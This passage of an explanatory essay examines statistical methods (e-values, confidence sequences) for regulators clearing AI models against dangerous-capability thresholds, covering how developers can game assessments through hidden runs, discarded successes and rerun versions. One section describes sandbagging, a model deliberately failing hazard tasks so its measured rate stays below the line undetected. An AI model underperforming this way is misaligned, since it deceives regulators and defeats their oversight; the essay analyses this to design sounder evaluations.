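Suppose a developer runs 20 independent assessments of a dangerous model and submits only the best. If each has a 5% chance of a false clearance, the chance that at least one clears the model is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With the bet on a 10% rate, only very long assessments come close to that figure. When each assessment has at most 83 attempts, a model at exactly 20% passes 3.1% of the time, and the best of 20 passes 47% of the time. With the ordinary test on 50 attempts, the best of 20 passes 63% of the time.

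Ville's inequality still holds for each of the 20 e-processes separately. But the developer submits the largest of the 20 e-values, and the guarantee does not cover that maximum because its expected value under the null hypothesis can exceed 1.

Hiding runs does even more damage when the developer can multiply the e-values of the runs that remain. Suppose the 20 assessments have only ten attempts each, and the developer submits only those with an e-value above 1, which are the ones with no successes (3.2) or one success (1.4). For a model whose true success rate is exactly 20%, the product reaches 20 about 84% of the time, after only 200 attempts in all. An ordinary p-value calculated from the same selected attempts would be just as misleading.

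Selective reporting already happens on AI leaderboards, where developers want high scores instead of low ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

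Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck alone could contribute. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would still have gained. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper is less clear about the gain from entering many versions. In one place it reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from 20 versions. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

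If the developer discloses every run, the regulator can combine the e-values by the rules described earlier, such as averaging. If the best of 20 e-values is 24 and the others average 0.5, the overall average is 1.7, far below the 20 needed for clearance. A regulator who has only the best e-value and the number of runs can divide the e-value by the number of runs. The result is also valid, because the missing e-values can't be negative and so it never exceeds the average. The best of 20 runs would then need an e-value of 400 for clearance.

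Both repairs depend on the developer reporting the true number of runs. If the developer reports only three of 20 runs, the regulator will ask for an e-value of 60, and the chance of a false clearance can still reach 29%. Singh and colleagues therefore want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once.

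### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

A developer can disclose every run and still mislead the regulator about how the developer would have bet before seeing the data. Ramdas and colleagues call this "e-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, and give the example of a statistician who tries many betting strategies on the same data and reports only the most profitable one.

This breaks the likelihood-ratio proof, in which the expected payout reduces to the sum of *q* over all possible records. The sum is 1 when the developer chooses *q* in advance. If they instead pick the best *q* for each record, it becomes

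Σ max over *q* of *q*(record),

which is more than 1. In the running example, choosing the best rate below 20% after 50 attempts gives an expected payout of about 3.5 for a model at exactly 20%.

At least at first, choosing the bet in hindsight raises the chance of a false clearance by less than this suggests. Fourteen failures in a row are enough for clearance, because a gambler who had staked everything each time would have 22.7. For a model at exactly 20%, the chance of a false clearance passes 5% at attempt 27 and reaches 6.6% by attempt 52, compared with about 2% for the bet declared in advance. With the hindsight bet, the chance then keeps rising, very slowly, towards 100%.

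The ordinary one-sided test doesn't have this weakness, because there is no bet to choose. With e-values, the developer can fix the problem by declaring the bet in advance. Declaring a learning rule or a mixture of bets still leaves them most of the flexibility they could legitimately want.

If the developer is supposed to maximise growth, declaring the bet also reveals which alternative they have in mind, and a reviewer can ask whether it is plausible. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that journal editors could reject a planned study before it starts if the alternative is implausible. They add that an ordinary test usually doesn't allow this check, because no single alternative corresponds to it.

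Even Grünwald's *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, which lets the regulator change the required strength of evidence after the data arrive, requires the e-value's formula to be fixed beforehand.

Leaving out attempts is more dangerous than choosing the bet. Each success halves the gambler's wealth, so deleting a success from the record doubles it. With 5 successes in 50 attempts, the gambler's wealth is 6.3. If the developer then decides that the grader was too generous on two of the successes and deletes those attempts, the wealth rises to 25 and the model passes.

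Developers may discard successes selectively in good faith, since people look harder for faults in results they dislike. Suppose a developer reviews every success, finds a reason to discard half of them and never reviews a failure. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% then has a recorded rate of 11%, and its wealth reaches 20 after about 108 recorded attempts on average. Discarding a third of the successes is enough to make eventual clearance certain. The proof no longer applies because it requires each bet to be fair given the past. A discarded success multiplies wealth by 1 instead of 0.5, so the average multiplier at a 20% success rate is more than 1.

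An ordinary test is vulnerable in the same way. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed and the developer discards 10 of the successes, the remaining 90 attempts give a p-value of about 2%. The remedy for both tests is to have somebody decide whether each attempt is valid without knowing its result. If an equipment failure leaves a result missing, the tester can count the attempt as a success. This can only reduce the gambler's wealth, so it can't cause a false clearance.

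The third choice is the scoring rule. Graders might disagree about whether a partly correct answer counts as a success, and a developer could calculate the e-value under five reasonable rules and submit the largest. If the model is dangerous under all five, the chance of a false clearance can approach 25%, although it will usually be much lower because the rules score most attempts the same way. The simplest protection is to choose the rule in advance. A regulator who worries about all five can instead use the smallest e-value. It can't exceed the e-value for any of the rules, so its expected value is at most 1 if the model is dangerous under at least one of them.

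### Stopping on information outside the record

The optional stopping theorem covers every stopping rule that a person could follow from the record alone. A developer who knows more than the record contains may be able to follow a rule that the theorem does not cover, such as "stop just before the next success."

Suppose a model always succeeds at a fifth of the tasks in a large collection and always fails at the rest. The developer has tried all the tasks in private. In the official assessment, the tester draws tasks at random, but the developer sees each one before deciding whether to go on. The developer runs each task the model will fail and ends the assessment before the model attempts the first one it can do. Every official attempt goes into the record, and the bets are the usual ones.

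The assessment ends after *k* failures with probability 0.2 × 0.8^*k*, when wealth is 1.125^*k*. The average wealth at stopping is therefore

Σ 0.2 × (0.8 × 1.125)^*k* = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2,

twice the limit for an e-value. The bets are fair to somebody who sees only the results, and far from fair to the developer.

Yet the developer has not raised the chance of clearance in this one assessment above 5%. To reach a wealth of 20, they still need 26 failures in a row, which happens 0.3% of the time. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) proves that this holds in general. Ville's inequality limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20, and knowing more about when to stop cannot raise that chance. The same applies to always-valid p-values and confidence sequences.

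The problem arises when the developer carries the e-value from one assessment into another. After stopping, they order a rerun on freshly drawn tasks, stop again before the first success and multiply the e-values. The combined record contains only failures, so the product is certain to reach 20 at the 26th failure. By then the developer has skipped an average of 6.5 tasks that the model could do. Unlike the developer with hidden runs, this one has reported every official attempt and every e-value.

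This problem is called a mismatch of filtrations. An e-process is valid for stopping rules that use a particular record, but it may fail for rules that use a more detailed one. Choe and Ramdas show that this can happen without any private knowledge of the future. They test whether a series of zeros and ones is random, meaning that its values are independent and have the same distribution. One of their e-processes uses only "conformal p-values", which measure how unusual each value is compared with the earlier ones. They generated random series in which 30% of the values were ones and stopped each series at the first run of five zeros.

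Over 10,000 series, the average e-value at stopping was 1.39. A universal inference e-process, which is valid for someone who sees the raw zeros and ones, averaged 0.25 under the same stopping rule. The first method is safe only if whoever decides when to stop does not look at the data, a condition Choe and Ramdas consider impractical. Ramdas and colleagues nevertheless treat choosing which record of the data to use as a legitimate part of the design. For example, when testing exchangeability, a gambler who sees only the conformal p-values has a useful test martingale, but one who sees every observation does not.

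Choe and Ramdas repair such an e-process with an adjuster, a formula that reduces the highest wealth so far to a value that remains valid however much the person stopping knows. An adjuster is an increasing function *A* that satisfies

∫ *A*(*e*)/*e*² d*e* ≤ 1, with the integral running from 1 to infinity.

The condition comes from Ville's inequality. Under the null hypothesis, the highest wealth reaches *e* with probability at most 1/*e*. In the worst case its probability density is therefore 1/*e*², and the integral is the average of the adjusted value. One adjuster is √*e*/2, the square-root calibrator from earlier applied to the always-valid p-value. The adjuster that Choe and Ramdas recommend as a default is

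*A*(*e*) = (*e* − 1 − log *e*) / (log *e*)².

| Highest wealth so far | Adjusted by √*e*/2 | Adjusted by the default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 118 |

For the developer who stops before every success, the square-root adjuster reduces the average e-value from 2 to 0.66, so rerunning is no longer a way to cheat. But adjustment also means that an honest developer needs much more evidence. Under the default formula, an adjusted e-value of 20 requires a wealth of about 950, which takes a model at 10% about 187 attempts on average instead of 82. Choe and Ramdas describe the loss as logarithmic, since for large values this formula divides wealth by roughly the square of its logarithm. They also prove that, in a certain sense, no general repair loses less.

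In a capability assessment, the tester can often make the adjustment unnecessary by drawing each task only after the developer has committed to running it. The next task then has a 20% chance of being one that the model can do, whatever the developer privately knows about the tasks, so the bet is fair from the developer's point of view as well.

Optional stopping does not affect an ordinary test if the analyst is committed to running it to its planned end, whatever the early data show. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, an analyst plans to collect 10,000 observations, looks at the results after 5,000, carries on to the end and gets a p-value of 4%. His boss asks what he would have done if the first 5,000 had been extremely one-sided, and he admits that he would have stopped. The p-value is therefore wrong, even though he collected the planned number of observations. An e-process valid for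 his record would not have this problem, because it allows him to stop at either 5,000 or 10,000.

### A new allowance for every version

Developers often modify a model after a bad result and test it again. The new version is a different model with its own null hypothesis, so its assessment starts with a wealth of 1 and a new 5% allowance. The guarantee limits the chance of clearing each dangerous version to 5%, but not the chance of clearing at least one of them. If a developer tests 20 dangerous versions, that chance can again reach 64%, even though the developer hides nothing this time.

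The developer has a strong incentive to start again. After 20 successes in 100 attempts, as in the earlier example, the chance of ever clearing a dangerous model is at most 0.06%. A trivial change to the model and a new version number would restore the limit to 5%, more than 80 times higher. Making the developer carry the old wealth forward would not solve this, because a large product would show only that at least one version is below the threshold, as with reruns on different tasks.

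One remedy is to divide a single 5% allowance among the versions. If the regulator knows there will be 20 versions, each gets 0.25% and needs an e-value of 400 instead of 20. Since log 400 is twice log 20, a version with a 10% success rate takes about 163 attempts on average instead of 82. An ordinary test needs a similar increase, from 83 attempts to 189, to keep 80% power.

Ramdas and Wang describe a procedure that makes better use of the e-values, however they are related. For each version, the regulator starts with its e-value, then averages it with the lowest e-value among the other versions, then with the two lowest, and so on until all are included. The version passes if the smallest of these figures is at least 20. Suppose three versions have e-values of 90, 8 and 1. The figures for the first are 90, 45.5 and 33, so it passes. The chance of clearing even one dangerous version is at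 most 5%.

The result also depends on how many versions the developer tests. If the developer later tests two more versions and both end with e-values close to zero, the final average for the best version falls to 19.8, and that version no longer qualifies. A regulator who has already cleared it would have to withdraw the clearance or give up the overall guarantee.

A schedule fixed in advance avoids this difficulty and needs no limit on the number of versions. The allowance might start at 2.5% for the first version and halve with each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But the 20th version would then need an e-value of about 21 million, which would take about 460 attempts on average at a 10% success rate. Late versions need less evidence if the allowances shrink more slowly. With allowances proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the 20th version needs an e-value of about 13,000,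 which takes about 260 attempts, and the first needs an e-value of 33 instead of 40.

These schedules work equally well for ordinary significance levels. They also require the regulator to know which version is which, because a developer could restart the schedule by registering the same model under a different company's name.

### When the model can do more than it shows

The failures so far all affect the evidence about a measured success rate. The tests can also measure the wrong rate, and then the regulator may clear a dangerous model even though every step of the proof is correct.

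One cause is weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts, tools or further training on similar tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts with the best methods but in only 10% with the developer's prompts. A test that bets on 10% will clear the model after about 82 attempts on average. This isn't a type I error by the test's definition, because the success rate under those prompts really is below 20%.

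Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, has the same effect. A developer might train a model to do badly on tasks that look like a hazard assessment, or the model might hold back without the developer intending it. If the model could succeed in 30% of attempts but deliberately fails two-thirds of those, its measured success rate is again 10%. If it does this consistently, the measured rate doesn't change, so the confidence sequence narrows around 10%, its running intersection stays non-empty, and the record doesn't reveal the underperformance.

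Collecting more data makes the result look stronger without making it more relevant. After 1,000 attempts at a measured rate of 10%, the gambler's wealth would typically be around 10^16, and the p-value from an ordinary test would also be tiny. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a related result about systems of several AI agents. If an analyst estimates a system's reliability with the wrong model of how the agents' failures are related, more data can narrow the interval around the wrong value until it excludes the true one, and the analyst cannot tell from the interval that this has happened.

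A regulator can allow for the gap between measured and true capability by lowering the threshold. If the tests bring out at least half of a model's ability, a measured rate below 10% implies a true capability below 20%, so the tester would bet against a rate of 10% instead of 20%. For a model with a measured rate of 5%, clearance would take about 179 attempts on average, compared with 32 against the original threshold. A model with a measured rate of 10% would have at most a 5% chance of passing. But the assumption that the tests bring out at least half can't be confirmed from the assessment's own record. It needs outside evidence, such as a comparison with what an independent team achieves on the same model.

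Another approach is to test several elicitation methods. Suppose the regulator lists ten and the tester keeps a separate record for each. As with the scoring rules, the smallest of the ten e-values is valid evidence against the claim that at least one method has a success rate of 20% or more. Clearance requires all ten e-values to reach 20, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time under every method would need about 820 attempts in total. Letting the developer choose the method for each attempt would not work, because the success rate could then be below 20% even if another method on the list reached 20%.

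The result covers only the ten methods on the list, much as a pass in Zhou and colleagues' audits covered only the auditor's own search. It also gives no protection against a model that holds back under all ten.

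## Do these methods suit a regulator who cannot watch the testing?

Whether these methods suit such a regulator depends on who bears the burden of proof and what the regulator can require of the developer. Statistical analysis can show how much each of these matters, but it can't determine either one.

### Who has to prove what

In the running example, the developer must refute the claim that the model is dangerous, so choosing when to stop testing can't raise the chance of a false clearance above 5%. The arrangement needs a legal default that models stay unreleased until cleared. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the burden of proof by not testing at all.

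Suppose instead that the developer may release the model unless the regulator refutes the claim that it is safe. The null hypothesis is now that the success rate is 20% or less, and the regulator bets on successes. If it suspects a rate of 30%, each success multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and each failure multiplies it by 0.875. The regulator raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20. Ville's inequality now limits the chance of a false alarm about a safe model. This protects the developer, but it doesn't limit the chance that the test misses a dangerous model.

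A developer who controls the testing can keep the alarm from ever sounding, even for a model that succeeds every time. The fastest way to raise the alarm is eight successes in a row, so stopping after seven attempts always avoids it. A developer who can track the regulator's wealth can test for longer and stop as soon as it reaches 13.3, the lowest level at which one more success would raise the alarm. The test is still anytime-valid, because its false alarm rate is zero.

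A regulator who carries the burden of proof therefore needs a minimum number of attempts that the developer can't cut short. A fixed-sample test needs about 155 attempts to detect a model at 30% with 90% power. A minimum is also useful when the developer carries the burden but can choose the number of attempts in an ordinary test. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows that a profit-seeking applicant whose product falls short of the standard does best with the smallest trial the rules allow, because a small trial costs less and its result depends more on chance. A model at 30% passes a 14-attempt test at the 5% level 0.7% of the time, about ten times as often as it passes a 50-attempt test.

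If the regulator can run its own tests on the public version after release, it must now prove that a cleared model is dangerous, but it decides for itself when to stop testing. Anytime validity is useful because the regulator can check the results every day without raising more false alarms.

### A margin below the line

A model with a true success rate of 19.9% is below the 20% danger line, so clearing it is not an error. If the developer spreads its bets over all rates below 20% and never stops testing, it is certain to clear such a model eventually. The table shows how long clearance takes on average when the bet matches the true rate, for a line at 20% and a stricter one at 15%.

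| True success rate | Line at 20% | Line at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 attempts | 59 attempts |
| 10% | 82 | 275 |
| 15% | 358 | at most a 5% chance of clearance |
| 19% | about 9,500 | at most a 5% chance of clearance |
| 19.9% | about 960,000 | at most a 5% chance of clearance |

An automated test could run 9,500 attempts, although finding that many fresh tasks might be hard. The result would be correct but not very reassuring, since a model at 19% is hardly safer than one at 20%. An ordinary test fixed at 100,000 attempts would have the same problem, because it would also clear a model at 19% almost every time. But when tests are small, models near the line rarely pass, and a regulator used to small tests may have come to rely on that without noticing. Once testing has no limit, the regulator has to set the line where it would accept any model just below it.

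If harm becomes unacceptable at 20%, the regulator might therefore test against 15%. This also makes the protection at 20% much stronger. With a bet on 10%, a model with a true rate of 20% would have at most about a 1 in 3,000 chance of ever passing. But a safe model with a rate of 10% would need more than three times as many attempts to pass as before. Any allowance for weak elicitation is in addition to this margin, because it corrects the measured rate itself.

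### Making a hopeless application unprofitable

The 5% limit applies to each dangerous model, but it doesn't limit how many of them developers submit, which depends partly on money. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that a useless drug passes 5% of the time. A company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million if approval is worth $100 million, but to gain $40 million if approval is worth $1 billion. In the second case, if useless drugs outnumber effective ones by twenty to one and the trial detects 80% of the effective ones, 56% of approved drugs will be useless. The paper proposes a contract in which the evidence sets a cap on the company's profit. A company that pays *C* for the trial and knows its product fails the standard can't expect to gain if the average cap is at most *C*, so the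 cap divided by *C* is an e-value. Every contract that deters such companies has this form. For a yes-or-no approval worth *R*, a failing product must pass with probability at most *C*/*R*, which is a strict limit when tests are cheap. If an AI assessment costs $100,000 and clearance is worth $1 billion, the limit would have to be 0.01% instead of 5%, and a model at 10% would need about 250 attempts on average instead of 82. The regulator could instead keep the 5% limit and charge a fee that brings the developer's cost to $50 million.

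The contract leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which also deter applicants. It assumes that applicants know whether their product fails, but companies are usually less certain. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) shows that an uncertain company's decision to apply can reveal something about how likely it thinks its product is to work. With a $10 million trial, a $100 million reward and a 5% test, a company that maximises expected profit will apply only if it gives its drug at least about a 5% chance of working. With a $1 billion reward, it will apply whatever it believes, so the regulator learns nothing about that belief from its decision to apply.

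### An approval process with e-values built in

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes an approval process for when neither the regulator nor the company knows how good the company's product is. The regulator first announces the standard for approval and the share of the company's costs that it will refund if it approves the product. The company then chooses the size of a trial, or gives up. The regulator sees the result, converts it into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier trials. If the combined e-value reaches 20, the regulator approves the product. Otherwise the company decides whether to run another trial, up to a fixed number of trials.

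For *X* cures among *n* patients and a required cure rate of θ, the e-value is

*E* = exp[*X* − *n* × log(1 + θ × (e − 1))],

where e is 2.718. It is valid because the average of exp(*X*) at a true cure rate of *p* is (1 + *p*(e − 1)) to the power *n*. Dividing by the same expression with θ in place of *p* gives an average of exactly 1 at the required rate and less than 1 below it.

The formula amounts to an implicit bet on a particular success rate. With a required cure rate of 50%, each cure multiplies the evidence by 1.46 and each failure multiplies it by 0.54, which is the same as a likelihood ratio for a bet on a cure rate of 73%. For a drug that cures 65% of patients, the evidence takes about 100 patients on average to reach 20, compared with 66 for a bet on the true rate. If the true rate is below 62%, the evidence tends to shrink, so a drug that cures 60% of patients would probably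 fail even though it is better than the standard. In the running example, the same formula amounts to a bet on a success rate of 8.4%, which happens to suit a model with a 10% success rate quite well. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that other e-values could replace it.

They tested the process in a simulation of antibiotic development, where high costs and low sales have driven many companies out. The drug cured 65% of patients against a standard of 50%, but the company didn't know this and began by treating every cure rate as equally likely. It could run up to four trials of at most 200 patients each. Each trial cost $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and approval would bring in $240 million, so four full trials would have cost more than the drug could earn.

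When approval was worth $2 billion to society, the best refund was 10.8% of the company's costs. It raised social utility, the benefit to society minus the refund, by about 5.5% compared with no refund, and made the company about 22% less likely to give up. Splitting the testing into stages raised social utility more. A company that can stop after a bad first trial risks less money by starting. Compared with a single trial of up to 800 patients, the staged process raised social utility by 50–60% if the single trial had no refund, and by more than 35% if it had the best refund.

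These figures don't carry over to tests for dangerous capabilities. The formula for social utility counts the full benefit of every approval, whether or not the product works, and the simulated drug did work, so there were no false approvals to count. With a hazardous AI model, false clearances are the main concern. Suppose half of the models submitted are dangerous, and 5% of these and 80% of the safe ones pass. Clearances then do more good than harm overall only if a false one does less than 16 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If it does more harm than that, the regulator should require an e-value well above 20, even with staged testing and refunds.

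The process also depends on the regulator receiving every trial result, since hidden trials would break the 5% limit here too.

### How drug regulators deal with flexibility

Drug regulators have decades of experience with applicants who run their own tests, and they usually demand more than one result at the 5% level. According to Bates and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically expects two trials that are each significant at a two-sided 5% level and favour the drug. A placebo would pass both 0.06% of the time, so this standard deters bad applications as well as rejecting them. If the trials cost $50 million and approval was worth $10 billion, a company that submitted a known placebo would lose $44 million on average. If the rule required only one of the two trials to succeed, the same company would expect to gain $444 million.

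ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), or E20, is the draft guideline mentioned earlier that allows only planned changes to a trial. ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025, and FDA issued it to American companies that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), labelled "Not for implementation". In August 2026, EMA's page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* still invited further examples of Bayesian methods, which suggests that the guideline was not yet final. Even planned changes meet some resistance. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies broadly praised the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design when a conventional one would need less explanation.

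The FDA issued a separate draft on Bayesian methods in January 2026. As Sokolova and Sokolov summarise it, a sponsor can justify its criterion for success in three ways. It can adjust the Bayesian threshold by simulation until the one-sided type I error rate is low enough, usually 2.5%. It can rely on the posterior probability directly, if the prior is an agreed summary of existing knowledge. Or it can weigh the loss from approving a useless drug against the loss from rejecting a good one. E-values fit most naturally with the first approach, because Ville's inequality provides the error limit without simulation. Sokolova and Sokolov also suggest running an e-value alongside the other two, for reviewers who want a limit on false approvals.

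Their strongest example for e-values is a trial whose schedule nobody can predict. REMAP-CAP was set up to compare pneumonia treatments and began enrolling Covid-19 patients within two days of the pandemic being declared. It eventually randomised more than 24,000 patients across 66 treatments in 15 countries, and the timing of its analyses depended on the course of the pandemic. E-values also let investigators continue a trial past its planned maximum, for example when deaths in a survival trial occur more slowly than expected.

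But irregular timing alone is a weak argument for e-values. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated five looks at random times, recalculating the group sequential boundaries for each schedule. The group sequential design had 86.8% power, compared with 67.9% for the e-value test. As long as the results don't influence when the looks happen, a spending function can handle an irregular schedule while losing much less power than an e-value test.

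The order of the patients can also change the verdict, as Sokolova and Sokolov's reanalysis of a 1965 trial of ulcer surgery shows. Seven of 100 patients died after operation A, compared with one of 100 after operation B and one of 100 after operation C. The original Bayesian analysis gave a 98% probability that A was more dangerous than B, and the same probability that it was more dangerous than C. The order of the patients was no longer available, so Sokolova and Sokolov put them in random order. The highest e-value for A against C was 45.8, which passed the threshold of 40, but for A against B it was only 15.3. The e-values differed because in one comparison all seven deaths after operation A came before the single death in the other group, while in the other comparison only five did. Any test that can stop early depends to some extent on the order of the data, but a drug regulator would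 still find it awkward to explain why two comparisons with the same totals had different verdicts.

Sokolova and Sokolov propose a compromise in which a group sequential test makes the decision and an e-value serves as a supplementary record. The sponsor would need to state in advance how the e-value can be used. If either test can lead to approval and each has a 2.5% error limit, the combined risk of a false approval may be as high as 5%. The sponsor also cannot turn to the e-value after the group sequential test has failed if that test used the full 2.5%. To keep the option of continuing, the sponsor could assign 2% to the group sequential test and 0.5% to the e-value, which would then have to reach 200.

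For most drug trials, group sequential designs look like the better choice for the main test. They have more power, regulators know them, and a trial that needs hospitals, patients and years of follow-up is hard to repeat in secret. That difficulty is the main practical reason to rely on a fixed plan, and it disappears when an AI developer can repeat an assessment quickly and at little cost. Drug regulators' preference for group sequential designs is therefore not a good guide to what an AI regulator should use.

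### Matching the method to the regulator's powers

| What the regulator can enforce | Suitable method | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A plan lodged beforehand, with a maximum number of attempts and no reruns | Fixed-sample or group sequential test, or a betting test designed for the deadline | A safe model that narrowly fails has no further route to clearance |
| A complete record of every attempt, but no maximum | E-process for clearance, with a confidence sequence for the estimate | Models just below the line eventually pass |
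| Its own access to the model, but no view of the developer's testing | A test that the regulator runs itself | The regulator may be worse than the developer at bringing out what the model can do |
| None of these | No statistical test is enough | The developer chooses what the regulator sees |

If the regulator can enforce a maximum, anytime validity mostly wastes power. But the maximum has to cover reruns too. If the developer can come back next month with another plan and another 5% error allowance, the case in the second row of the table applies.

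E-values are most useful for the second row, where the regulator needs the whole record but not the developer's reasons for stopping. This kind of supervision may be easier to provide, because a regulator can require a log but can't inspect a developer's intentions.

In the third row, the regulator runs its own tests and doesn't depend on the developer's record. It decides when testing stops, so it can commit to an ordinary fixed-sample test and get that test's full power. E-values become useful if the regulator expects to extend the test or combine its result with one from another laboratory.

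A regulator can rely on a log only as far as it can check the entries. The developer's evidence consists of the model's failures, which are easy to fake because anyone can produce a wrong answer. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts and the developer records ten of the successes as failures. The bet on a 10% rate then ends with wealth of 39 instead of 0.012, and the model passes. If the log contains the model's full outputs, the regulator can regrade 23 of the 90 recorded failures, chosen at random, and has a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry. If the log contains only grades, the regulator would have to test the model again, which could take as many attempts as the original assessment. Regrading doesn't help if the developer can replace the outputs, so they have to be logged in a system the developer can't edit.

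The rights in an AI law or an evaluator's contract determine which row of the table applies, whatever the document calls the evaluation. A regulator with a right only to the developer's summary report is in the last row, however sophisticated the report's statistics. An evaluator with two weeks of access to the model is in the third row, provided that the model is the version the developer will release. To reach the second row, the regulator needs a right to the records of all attempts at the hazardous tasks, including internal attempts made before the official assessment. To reach the first, it also needs the power to refuse a further assessment of the same model. If a contract lets the developer veto publication of an unfavourable result, everyone except the evaluator again faces the problem of hidden runs.

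### What to fix in advance and what to log

Sokolova and Sokolov advise trial sponsors to write down what information was available at each look and which changes it could justify. For an AI assessment without a maximum, the regulator and the developer would have to agree on the following before the first attempt:

- the danger line, including any margin, and the population of tasks to which it applies;
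- the prompts, tools and other elicitation methods, and who may change them;
- the scoring rule, with graders who don't know how a grade would affect the outcome;
- the bet, or the rule by which the bet learns from earlier attempts;
- the e-value that clearance requires, and each version's share of the 5% allowance;
- the rule for combining reruns, and the status of a model whose assessment stops without clearance.

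During the testing, the log would record:

- each task, at the moment the tester draws it and before the model attempts it;
- the exact version of the model, its settings and its full output;
- the stake, with a time stamp that shows it came before the result;
- every grade, exclusion and equipment failure, with the name of the person who made each decision;
- every pause and restart.

Under the rule for reruns, a single e-value of zero erases all earlier evidence. Ramdas and Wang suggest that the parties could avoid this by agreeing to stake only half of the accumulated wealth on each new study, which replaces the study's e-value *E* with (1 + *E*)/2. In the earlier example with e-values of 9.8 and 6.8, the total would be 38 instead of 66, still enough for clearance, and a rerun with an e-value of zero would leave 4.9 instead of nothing. The parties must choose the fraction before the rerun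 begins.

One log can also serve several regulators with different standards. Ramdas and Wang imagine wealthier countries starting a vaccination programme when the combined e-value from all trials exceeds 20, while poorer ones wait for 100. AI regulators could share a log too. A regulator that cleared a model at 20 would keep its 5% error limit, and one that waited for 100 would have a 1% limit. They would not need to agree on a testing schedule.
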